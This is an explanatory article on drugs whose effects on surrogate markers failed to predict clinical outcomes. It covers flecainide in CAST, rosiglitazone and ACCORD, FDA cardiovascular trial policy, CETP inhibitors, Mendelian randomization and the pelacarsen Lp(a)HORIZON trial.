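With each heartbeat, an electrical wave spreads through the heart muscle. Flecainide slows this wave by blocking the sodium channels that let each cell fire. In healthy muscle the wave slows fairly evenly. Muscle that is short of blood already conducts slowly and unevenly, and further slowing can block the wave along one path while it continues slowly along another. If the tissue beyond the block is ready to fire again when the slow wave reaches it, the wave can travel back and keep circling. This process, called re-entry, can turn into fibrillation. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, consider this the likely cause of the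 deaths in CAST. If so, the slowed conduction that lets the drug stop stray beats also makes it dangerous whenever blood supply fails.

Some evidence supports this. In *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues divided the CAST patients by type of heart attack. In one type, called non-Q-wave after its pattern on an electrocardiogram, more of the threatened muscle tends to survive and remain vulnerable to ischaemia. The drugs multiplied the risk by 8.7 in these patients and by 1.7 in the others (*The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy*). These figures are uncertain because each subgroup had so few deaths. Experiments in dogs also point to ischaemia. When researchers briefly blocked a coronary artery, flecainide caused dangerous rhythms at concentrations that doctors aim for in patients, about a twentieth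 of those needed in dogs with healed heart attacks (*Narrow therapeutic index drugs*).

The theory also fits the equal number of non-fatal events. Patients in both groups probably had new episodes of ischaemia about equally often, but those on the drugs were less likely to survive them. Flecainide also weakens the heart's contraction, which may be why 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after another heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. A count of extra beats would not detect any of this. In the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the statistician Thomas Fleming used CAST as an example of a drug harming patients in a way that the surrogate does not measure.

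### How many people died in ordinary practice

The best-known estimate is from the writer Thomas Moore, who claimed in *Deadly Medicine* (1995) that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more than 50,000 people during two years in which CAST was enrolling patients. *Testing Treatments* says that the drugs killed more Americans every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. Moore's figure is lower, at about 25,000 a year, or roughly half of those combat deaths.

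In CAST, encainide and flecainide caused 4.8 extra deaths per hundred patients over ten months. If 200,000 people had taken the drugs for two years at that risk, roughly 23,000 would have died from them. The true number was probably much lower, because many users had a different rhythm disorder and had never had a heart attack. Moore's total can therefore be right only if older antiarrhythmics, which far more people took, were also killing patients. That is possible, since Fleming lists quinidine among the drugs that raised death rates, but CAST did not test the older drugs.

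In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997), Anderson, Pratt and colleagues looked for excess deaths from the two drugs in national statistics. The age-adjusted US death rate from coronary disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the drugs were near their peak, and to 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. They found no temporary rise in the death rate, and calculated that even 6,000 extra deaths a year would have been detectable.

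Their analysis is good evidence that the two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, did not add tens of thousands of deaths a year, but it is weaker evidence about antiarrhythmics as a whole. Total antiarrhythmic sales fell slightly as the two drugs came into wider use, so they mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were about as dangerous, the switch would not have changed the national death rate. Better treatment of heart attacks was also spreading in those years and could have hidden a small increase in deaths. Encainide and flecainide could therefore still have caused deaths in the low thousands a year, but nobody has measured the number.

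### What changed in practice and in trials

The institute announced the results through the press in April 1989, before doctors had seen any data. Frightened patients called their doctors, who knew no more than the newspapers had reported, and the Ohio State Medical Association protested. The government believed that informing doctors first would have taken months and that patients might have died in the meantime.

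The FDA and the manufacturers narrowed the labels to life-threatening arrhythmias, and sales of the two drugs and their close relatives fell by 75 percent. Doctors were slower to stop prescribing the older drugs. US prescriptions for the broader class fell from 5.5 million in 1995 to 2.4 million in 2000, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*.

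Researchers also changed what they measured. *Can antiarrhythmic drugs survive survival trials* argued that a reduction in overall mortality was the only meaningful endpoint for these drugs. Counting only arrhythmic deaths would miss deaths that a drug causes in other ways, as the deaths from shock in CAST suggest. Implantable defibrillators, which detect fibrillation and deliver an electric shock, later reduced overall mortality in trials and became the main way to prevent sudden death in many high-risk patients.

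Encainide and moricizine eventually left the market. Flecainide is still a common treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, in people without serious heart damage. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have applied CAST's results too broadly by withholding the drug from almost everyone with structural heart disease, when most patients in the trial had had a heart attack within the previous month. They cite a study of people with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease, in which 9.1 percent of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3 percent on another class of antiarrhythmics. The difference is so large that much of it probably arose because doctors gave flecainide to healthier patients, even though the researchers tried to match the groups. Karakasis and colleagues say that such data are too weak to change practice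 without new prospective studies.

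## Rosiglitazone and intensive glucose lowering: blood sugar as the target

Haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c), the standard measure of average blood sugar, is a better surrogate than a count of extra heartbeats, because lowering it protects the eyes and kidneys of people with diabetes. But most people with diabetes die of heart disease or strokes, and HbA1c has been a poor guide to how a treatment affects the heart. The drug rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c but doubled the risk of heart failure. In ACCORD, a large trial, more patients died when doctors tried to bring HbA1c down to normal.

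### What HbA1c predicts

Glucose in the blood sticks to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached. Red cells circulate for months, so HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Doctors usually diagnose diabetes when HbA1c is 6.5 percent or above.

High blood sugar damages the small vessels that supply the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and randomized trials show that lowering it reduces this damage. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which studied type 1 diabetes, such damage appeared or worsened about 60 percent less often in the group with an average HbA1c of about 7 percent than in the group with an average of about 9 percent.

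The evidence on the large vessels of the heart and brain came mostly from observational studies. In studies cited by Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with an 18 percent higher risk of cardiovascular events, a 12 to 14 percent higher risk of death, and a 37 percent higher risk of eye disease or kidney failure. These figures adjust for other risk factors, but people with high HbA1c may still be sicker in ways that nobody measured. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study, a randomized trial of tighter blood sugar control, found fewer diabetes complications overall but no significant effect on cardiovascular events or deaths. A reduction in large-vessel disease appeared only in follow-up after the trial had ended, according to *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c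 and All-Cause Mortality*.

### Rosiglitazone and the 2007 meta-analysis

Rosiglitazone, a thiazolidinedione that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, makes the body more sensitive to insulin by activating the receptor PPAR-gamma. This receptor affects dozens of genes, so side effects unrelated to blood sugar were always possible. The FDA approved the drug in 1999 because it lowered blood glucose and HbA1c, but the approval trials were too small to show its effect on heart attacks or deaths. According to the review *Thiazolidinediones*, some early trials had more cardiovascular events on rosiglitazone than on placebo, and the European regulator asked for a long-term study in 2000.

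Before that study finished, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) pooled 42 randomized trials lasting more than 24 weeks. Many were unpublished, and their results came from a registry on the company's website.

| | Rosiglitazone | Comparison group | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15,560 | 12,283 | |
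| Heart attacks | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |

When events are this rare, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks. Nissen and Wolski compared the groups within each trial before combining the results, which is the right approach because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. Adding up the raw totals instead makes rosiglitazone look slightly safer, with heart attacks in 0.55 percent of patients on the drug and 0.59 percent of the others. This is partly because one large trial, ADOPT, assigned twice as many people to other drugs as to rosiglitazone, which added many heart attacks to the comparison total.

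### Objections to the meta-analysis

Nissen and Wolski acknowledged most of the weaknesses in their analysis. The trials were not designed to study heart disease, and most had no independent committee to check the reported heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski had only summary figures for each trial, so they could not tell when events happened. There were so few heart attacks, and the lower bound of the confidence interval (1.03) was so close to 1, that reclassifying a handful of cases could have made the result statistically insignificant.

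Critics also objected to how the analysis handled trials with few or no events. In a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, 15 had no cardiovascular events and another 21 had events in only one group, according to *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*. In two-thirds of those trials, more patients dropped out of the control group than the rosiglitazone group. If researchers stopped counting events once a patient left, this imbalance would have made rosiglitazone look worse than it was.

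The review *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks was not significant under other, arguably better, statistical methods, although every meta-analysis it examined estimated a higher risk. Sonal Singh and Yoon Loke, who had published one of these meta-analyses, also wrote in *Rosiglitazone*, a reply to Friedrich and colleagues, that the estimated risk stayed about the same whichever method researchers used. Their own analysis of four longer trials gave a relative risk of 1.42 for heart attacks, but it included the two largest trials from the 2007 paper, so it is not independent support.

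In July 2007 an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of ischaemic heart problems, but it also voted to keep the drug on the market.

### The RECORD trial

RECORD, the study the European regulator had requested, enrolled 4,447 people whose blood sugar was too high on one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone, and the other half took the two older drugs together. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2009) reported the results in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy*. After an average of 5.5 years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group had died of cardiovascular causes or gone to hospital with a cardiovascular problem. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.16.

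This is good evidence against a large increase in cardiovascular illness overall, but it does not settle whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attacks. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both no effect and the 43 percent increase in the meta-analysis. The trial was also open-label, so doctors who knew what a patient was taking might have investigated or reported chest pain differently.

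Heart failure led to hospital admission or death in 61 patients on rosiglitazone, compared with 29 in the other group (hazard ratio 2.10, confidence interval 1.35 to 3.27). That is about one extra case for every 70 patients over the length of the trial. Singh and Loke had found almost the same ratio, 2.09, and the mechanism is well understood. Drugs of this class make the body retain fluid, which gives a weak heart more blood to pump. Neither side of the dispute over heart attacks denies this risk, and an HbA1c test cannot detect it.

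### Restrictions in 2010 and their removal in 2013

In September 2010 the FDA limited rosiglitazone to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other medicines, and the European Medicines Agency suspended it. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre, said that experts disagreed about what to do mainly because the risk was so uncertain (Drug Topics' *FDA restricts access to Avandia, cites increased cardiovascular risks*). The FDA also halted TIDE, a trial comparing rosiglitazone with standard treatment and with pioglitazone, a drug of the same class. Stopping the trial protected participants from a possible cardiovascular risk but ended the best chance of measuring that risk.

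The FDA instead required a second look at RECORD. Researchers at Duke University searched the original data for possible deaths, heart attacks and strokes, asked the trial sites for missing documents, and judged each case without knowing which drug the patient had taken. Their findings, published in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013), agreed with the original ones. According to BioCentury's *Re-adjudication replays RECORD results*, 6.3 percent of patients on rosiglitazone died from any cause, compared with 7.2 percent in the comparison group. Husten (2013), in *Report on the RECORD Trial Released*, predicted that critics would not be satisfied. They had some reason to be dissatisfied, because a review of old records cannot recover heart attacks that no doctor recorded or add the events needed to narrow the confidence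 interval.

In November 2013 the FDA removed the prescribing restrictions, saying the RECORD data "do not confirm the signal of increased risk" from 2007 (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). The remaining safety programme ended in 2015. The consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills had objected in 2013 that there was no new evidence to justify the change, and it continued to tell readers not to use the drug.

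It therefore remains unclear whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attack. The FDA's conclusion is reasonable if it means that no one has shown an increase compared with metformin and sulfonylureas, but the data are too limited to rule one out.

### The ACCORD trial

A single drug can fail because of its side effects even if lowering blood sugar is good for the heart. The ACCORD trial instead tested blood sugar itself as a target. It was funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which had also run CAST, and took place at 77 centres in the United States and Canada. It enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a median HbA1c of 8.1 percent who had cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it.

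The investigators randomly assigned patients to an intensive group, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6 percent, or a standard group, which aimed for 7.0 to 7.9 percent. Doctors could prescribe any approved drug in any combination. They saw patients in the intensive group more often, and changed the type or dose of drugs about four times a year, compared with twice in the standard group. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment in February 2008, 17 months early, because too many patients in that group were dying:

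| | Intensive | Standard | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median HbA1c from one year onwards | 6.4% | 7.5% | |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 | 371 | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 3.6% | 4.6% | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.92) |
| Cardiovascular death | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.35 (1.04 to 1.76) |
| Death from any cause | 257 | 203 | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |

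That was one extra death for every 95 patients treated for an average of 3.5 years. Based on the observational figures, a gap of 1.1 points in HbA1c should have meant about 17 percent fewer cardiovascular events and 13 percent fewer deaths. The result for cardiovascular events is compatible with that prediction, since the confidence interval extends to a 22 percent reduction, but the result for deaths is not.

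Chance may have enlarged the difference in deaths, because the confidence interval nearly reaches 1 and trials stopped early for harm tend to overstate that harm. Two similar trials, ADVANCE and the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial, also found less small-vessel disease and no significant effect on their main cardiovascular outcome, but neither found a significant increase in deaths. After about nine years of follow-up in ACCORD, overall deaths no longer differed significantly between the groups, although cardiovascular deaths were still 20 percent higher in the intensive group (*Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes*).

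### Explanations for the extra deaths

Hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, is an obvious possible cause of the extra deaths because it can disturb the heart's rhythm. About 10.5 percent of the intensive group needed medical help for it, compared with 3.5 percent of the standard group. But the committee that classified deaths attributed only one death in each group to probable hypoglycaemia. Among patients who had a severe episode, the death rate was higher under standard treatment than under intensive treatment, according to *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes*. Hypoglycaemia could still have caused deaths that doctors attributed to heart disease, since low glucose is hard to establish after death.

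Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found evidence against a second possibility, that an HbA1c near 6 percent is itself harmful to such patients. Within the intensive group, each additional percentage point of average HbA1c was associated with a 66 percent higher risk of death, and the group's excess risk appeared only among patients whose average stayed above 7 percent. Patients whose HbA1c barely fell in the first year also seemed to do worse than those with large falls, which is evidence against a rapid drop being the cause.

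One possible explanation is that doctors kept adding drugs for patients who did not respond, exposing them to the side effects without the benefit. Non-responders may also have been sicker or less able to take their pills. The analysis groups patients by what happened after randomization, so it cannot separate these explanations.

The drugs may have contributed to the deaths. Patients in the intensive group took more drugs of every class, and about nine in ten received rosiglitazone at some point, compared with fewer than six in ten in the standard group. After three years they had gained an average of 3.5 kilograms, compared with 0.4 kilograms in the standard group. Gerstein and colleagues found no link between the deaths and either rosiglitazone or weight gain, but the trial was not designed to test individual drugs. Researchers still have no conclusive explanation, according to *Search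 for the glycated hemoglobin target minimizing mortality*.

### The FDA's demand for cardiovascular trials

In December 2008, after the rosiglitazone dispute and ACCORD, the FDA told companies to show that new drugs for type 2 diabetes did not cause an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk. HbA1c remained the main measure of whether a drug worked (MedPath's *FDA issues guidance for cardiovascular risk assessment of novel antidiabetic agents*). Companies also had to include high-risk patients in their trials and have an independent committee judge cardiovascular events.

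The guidance required the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was still above 1.3, the company had to run another trial after approval to show it was below 1.3. For a drug with no real effect on risk, a trial needs about 120 events to have a 90 percent chance of meeting the 1.8 limit and about 610 to have the same chance of meeting the 1.3 limit. Companies therefore ran trials with thousands of patients for several years, mostly comparing the new drug with placebo while doctors adjusted patients' other treatment as usual.

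Three of these trials tested drugs from different classes. Saxagliptin prolongs the action of gut hormones that release insulin, empagliflozin makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, and liraglutide imitates one of the gut hormones, GLP-1. The trials were SAVOR-TIMI 53 (2013), EMPA-REG OUTCOME (2015) and LEADER (2016):

| Drug | HbA1c reduction compared with placebo (points) | Hazard ratio for heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | Hazard ratio for hospital admission with heart failure |
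|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51) |
| Empagliflozin | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) | 0.65 (0.50 to 0.85) |
| Liraglutide | 0.4 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | 0.87 (0.73 to 1.05) |

The reductions in HbA1c were all small, yet saxagliptin increased admissions for heart failure by about a quarter and empagliflozin cut them by about a third. Empagliflozin also reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38 percent, although the difference in HbA1c between its trial groups was at most about half of that in ACCORD. Lower blood sugar probably explains little of that benefit. A related drug, dapagliflozin, later helped people with heart failure whether or not they had diabetes. A regulator looking only at HbA1c would have missed the harm from saxagliptin and greatly undervalued empagliflozin.

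### Where the demand stands now

The FDA considered the policy a success and then proposed to relax it. The trials had shown that new diabetes drugs "do not have excess ischemic cardiovascular risk", an FDA official said in RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. In March 2020 the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance and issued a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), which was still a draft in May 2026. Under the draft, the FDA would ask for broader safety data instead of asking every company to rule out a set degree of cardiovascular risk. The data would include at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, with minimum numbers of patients who are older or have heart or kidney disease.

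A company can therefore once again win traditional approval by showing that its drug lowers HbA1c, without running a large cardiovascular trial. The newer safety data would cover a wider range of harms, but they could easily miss one like the increase in heart failure with saxagliptin. At the rates in saxagliptin's trial, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would produce about 66 admissions for heart failure, compared with about 53 in a placebo group of the same size, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

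## Torcetrapib and pelacarsen: better blood lipids without fewer heart attacks

LDL cholesterol predicts how a drug will affect the heart much better than HbA1c does. Statins and several other kinds of drug lower LDL, and in large trials they reduced heart attacks and strokes. That success encouraged drug companies to target other fats in the blood. Torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, but patients who took it died at a higher rate than those who did not. Pelacarsen cut lipoprotein(a), an inherited risk factor, by 78 percent, but its investigators reported in November 2026 that it had not reduced heart attacks or strokes.

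### LDL cholesterol as a working surrogate

Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels inside particles of fat and protein called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles can lodge in the wall of an artery and build up into plaque. If the plaque ruptures, a clot forms over it and can cause a heart attack or stroke. Statins slow the liver's production of cholesterol, and liver cells respond by making more of the receptors that pull LDL out of the blood. PCSK9 inhibitors block a protein that destroys those receptors.

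*Randomised trial of cholesterol lowering in 4444 patients with coronary heart disease* (1994), a Scandinavian trial of the statin simvastatin, gave the first convincing evidence that lowering LDL cholesterol saves lives. Over about five years, 182 patients on the drug died, compared with 256 on placebo. In *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol* (2010), the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. Each fall of 39 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in LDL cholesterol reduced major vascular events by 22 percent.

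The relationship also holds for other drugs. Kausik Ray, a professor of public health at Imperial College London, said in an interview that five ways of lowering LDL have reduced cardiovascular events (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*).

The VESALIUS-CV trial tested the PCSK9 inhibitor evolocumab in 12,257 people with atherosclerosis (plaque in the arteries) or diabetes who had never had a heart attack or stroke. Over a median of 4.6 years, 336 people on evolocumab had a heart attack or ischaemic stroke or died of coronary disease, compared with 443 on placebo. *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* (2025) reports a hazard ratio of 0.75 (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.86). Evolocumab prevented such an event in roughly one of every 55 people treated over five years.

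Regulators therefore accept LDL cholesterol as a surrogate endpoint with some confidence. Enlicitide, the first PCSK9 inhibitor in pill form, won approval in July 2026 because it lowered LDL by more than half, before any trial had measured its effect on heart attacks. Ray expects it to work because it acts on the same protein as the injected drugs. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the pill has no harmful effect of its own.

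### Torcetrapib in the ILLUMINATE trial

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry cholesterol back to the liver, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. In *High-density lipoprotein cholesterol and cardiovascular disease*, Gordon, Probstfield and colleagues (1989) found that each additional 1 mg/dL of HDL cholesterol was associated with a 2 to 3 percent lower risk of coronary disease. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL and lowered LDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. The drug therefore appeared to improve two risk factors.

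The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All of them took the statin atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL cholesterol by 72 percent and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25 percent. If the observational figures for HDL had reflected cause and effect, a rise of that size would have at least halved coronary disease. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because too many patients on the drug were dying. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) reported the results in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*:

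| | Torcetrapib and atorvastatin | Atorvastatin alone | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,533 | 7,534 | |
| Major cardiovascular events | 464 | 373 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Deaths from any cause | 93 | 59 | 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19) |

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 millimetres of mercury, lowered potassium in the blood and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. These effects did not come from blocking CETP. *Torcetrapib-induced blood pressure elevation is independent of CETP inhibition* (Forrest, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2008) showed that the drug raised blood pressure even in mice and rats, which have no CETP, and that it made adrenal cells release more aldosterone in the laboratory.

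The off-target effects probably explain only part of the harm. In trials of blood pressure drugs, a difference of 5 millimetres of mercury in blood pressure changes the rate of major cardiovascular events by about 10 percent, but torcetrapib raised that rate by 25 percent. Deaths from cancer and infection also rose, possibly by chance, and higher blood pressure would not cause those.

### Three more drugs that raised HDL

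ILLUMINATE could not settle whether raising HDL was useless or whether torcetrapib's side effects had cancelled out a real benefit. Three other companies had CETP inhibitors without the effect on aldosterone, and their trials answered the question. These were dal-OUTCOMES (2012), ACCELERATE (2017) and REVEAL (2017):

| Drug | Patients | Change in HDL cholesterol | Hazard or rate ratio for the main cardiovascular outcome |
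|---|---|---|---|
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +31 to 40% | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +133% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

Only anacetrapib helped, and its benefit was about what its effect on LDL and similar particles alone would predict, so doubling HDL seems to have added nothing.

The evacetrapib result also raises doubts about LDL cholesterol as a surrogate, since the drug lowered it by 31 percent without preventing cardiovascular events. The trial lasted only a little over two years, which may partly explain the result. CETP inhibitors also remove cholesterol from LDL particles, so LDL cholesterol falls more than the number of particles does. If the particles damage arteries, the usual blood test made evacetrapib look more effective than it was.

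### Mendelian randomization

Genetic studies gave a second reason to doubt that raising HDL prevents heart attacks. Mendelian randomization uses inherited differences between people to test whether a biomarker causes a disease or merely accompanies it.

Researchers first find a genetic variant that raises or lowers the biomarker. A parent passes on one of their two copies of each gene at random, and diet, smoking and illness later in life cannot change which copy the child received. Researchers compare how often the disease occurs in carriers and non-carriers. If the biomarker causes the disease, the disease should be more or less common in carriers, in proportion to how far the variant shifts the biomarker. To estimate the effect of a one-unit change in the biomarker, researchers divide the variant's effect on disease (the logarithm of the odds ratio) by its effect on the biomarker.

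In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) used genetic variation to test whether higher HDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks. Carriers of one variant have HDL cholesterol about 5 mg/dL higher than noncarriers, with similar levels of other lipids. Based on the association seen in observational studies, carriers should have had 13 percent fewer heart attacks. Their odds ratio for heart attack was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11, so higher HDL had apparently not protected them.

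The method can go wrong if carriers differ from non-carriers in some other way, such as ancestry, or if the variant affects the disease by a route that bypasses the biomarker. Even without these problems, the result describes a difference that lasts from birth, whereas a drug trial usually lasts a few years and begins in late middle age. *Effect of long-term exposure to lower low-density lipoprotein cholesterol beginning early in life* (Ference, Yoo and colleagues, 2012) estimated that a lifelong reduction of 39 mg/dL in LDL cholesterol lowers coronary risk by about 54 percent, compared with the 22 percent reduction in vascular events in statin trials.

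### The genetic case against lipoprotein(a)

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL particle with an extra protein, apolipoprotein(a), attached. About one person in five has a raised level. The level is mostly genetic, and diet and exercise barely affect it, as epocrates' *First major trial of Lp(a) lowering fails to cut CV events* (2026) explains. People with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as people with the lowest, according to American Heart Association figures in CNN's *Experimental drug fails to reduce heart risks despite lowering harmful cholesterol*.

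Lp(a) suits Mendelian randomization unusually well because a single gene, LPA, controls much of the variation in its levels. A segment of the gene repeats a different number of times in different people. Fewer repeats make a smaller protein, which the liver releases in larger amounts. Kamstrup, Tybjærg-Hansen and colleagues (2009) used this variation in *Genetically elevated lipoprotein(a) and increased risk of myocardial infarction*, a study of people in Copenhagen, and found that each doubling of Lp(a) due to genetics raised the risk of a heart attack by 22 percent.

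In *Genetic variants associated with Lp(a) lipoprotein level and coronary disease*, Clarke, Peden and colleagues (2009) checked whether LPA variants might cause disease other than through Lp(a) levels. The link between the variants and coronary disease disappeared once they adjusted for Lp(a) levels, as expected if the variants act through Lp(a).

So Lp(a) had passed a test that HDL had failed. An earlier trial of alirocumab, a PCSK9 inhibitor, also seemed to support the case for Lp(a). PCSK9 inhibitors lower Lp(a) by about 25 percent as a side effect, according to TIMI's *Lipoprotein(a) Levels, Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Benefit of Evolocumab* (2026). Among patients on alirocumab, each 5 mg/dL fall in Lp(a) was associated with 2.5 percent fewer cardiovascular events, after adjusting for LDL.

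### The Lp(a)HORIZON trial

Pelacarsen is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand of genetic material. It binds to the RNA that liver cells use to make apolipoprotein(a), and the cells then destroy that RNA. Novartis first funded a trial that counted heart attacks and strokes, rather than seeking approval based on lower Lp(a) alone. Steven Nissen, a co-author of the 2007 rosiglitazone meta-analysis, led the trial.

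Lp(a)HORIZON enrolled 8,323 people in 42 countries who had Lp(a) of at least 70 mg/dL and either diseased leg arteries or a previous heart attack or ischaemic stroke. Investigators randomly assigned them to monthly injections of pelacarsen or placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. The main outcome was the time to a non-fatal heart attack, a non-fatal stroke, an urgent procedure to reopen a coronary artery, or death from cardiovascular disease. The investigators planned to analyse this outcome in all patients and separately in those with Lp(a) of at least 90 mg/dL, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Phase III Lp(a)HORIZON pelacarsen reduces Lp(a) not cardiovascular events*.

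Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by a mean of 78 percent but did not change the time to a major cardiovascular event (American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026)). Most people in the field had expected the trial to succeed, and an AI trial simulator had also forecast success. The first five rows of the table below are from the main paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as summarized in HealthDay's *AHA* (2026). The figures on stopping treatment are from BioSpace's *Details from Novartis' failed cardiovascular trial offer 'little silver lining' for rivals* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Trial failures of Novartis, Novo Nordisk heart drugs leave experts guessing*.

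| | Pelacarsen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,157 | 4,165 |
| Lp(a) at 12 months (nanomoles per litre) | 64.4 | 233.4 |
| Major cardiovascular event | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| The same, in patients with Lp(a) of at least 90 mg/dL | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Serious adverse events | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| Stopped treatment early | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Stopped because of adverse effects | 20.6% | 7.5% |

These percentages amount to about 1,015 major events over a median of 4.7 years, slightly more than the 993 planned. The simple ratio of the two rates is 1.02, with a range of about 0.9 to 1.15 after allowing for chance. Nissen told CNN that the result "wasn't a near miss", and these figures make a true reduction of 20 percent very unlikely.

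Some press reports gave a more favorable count of 380 events on pelacarsen and 434 on placebo. BioSpace took it from a secondary paper in *NEJM Evidence* and called it a subgroup analysis, but the reported percentages (9.1 and 10.4) match these counts only if they are calculated from the full trial groups. The count probably excludes events that happened after patients stopped treatment. Far more people stopped pelacarsen than placebo, so the pelacarsen group would have had less time in which events were counted, and its lower number is not evidence of benefit.

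### Explanations for the neutral result

The high dropout rate, the simplest explanation for pelacarsen's lack of benefit, is probably not enough to account for it. If the 35 percent of patients who stopped pelacarsen did so halfway through on average, the group spent about a sixth of the trial off the drug. That would shrink a 20 percent benefit to about 17 percent, which the trial should still have detected. Among patients who took their injections without interruption, 11 percent of those on pelacarsen had an event, compared with 10.1 percent on placebo. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people who stay on a drug may differ from those who stop, but it shows no sign of a hidden benefit.

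A second possibility is that pelacarsen did not lower Lp(a) far enough. The difference between the groups at 12 months was 169 nanomoles per litre, or roughly 70 to 80 mg/dL (the conversion is inexact because the particles vary in size). Researchers had estimated beforehand how much would be needed to cut events by about a fifth:

- epocrates cites modelling that put it at 50 mg/dL over five years, with a range from 27 to 138.
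- Blaha (2026), in *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)*, gave 66 to 90 mg/dL, based on two studies.
- Burgess, Ference and colleagues (2018), in *Association of LPA Variants With Risk of Coronary Disease*, calculated that it takes about 100 mg/dL to match the benefit of lowering LDL by 39 mg/dL.

Even the last of these estimates implies that pelacarsen should have prevented about one event in six, or one in seven after allowing for dropouts. The trial's result is hard to reconcile with that, although it doesn't rule out the most pessimistic end of the estimates. The patients with the highest levels, who had the most to gain, also did no better.

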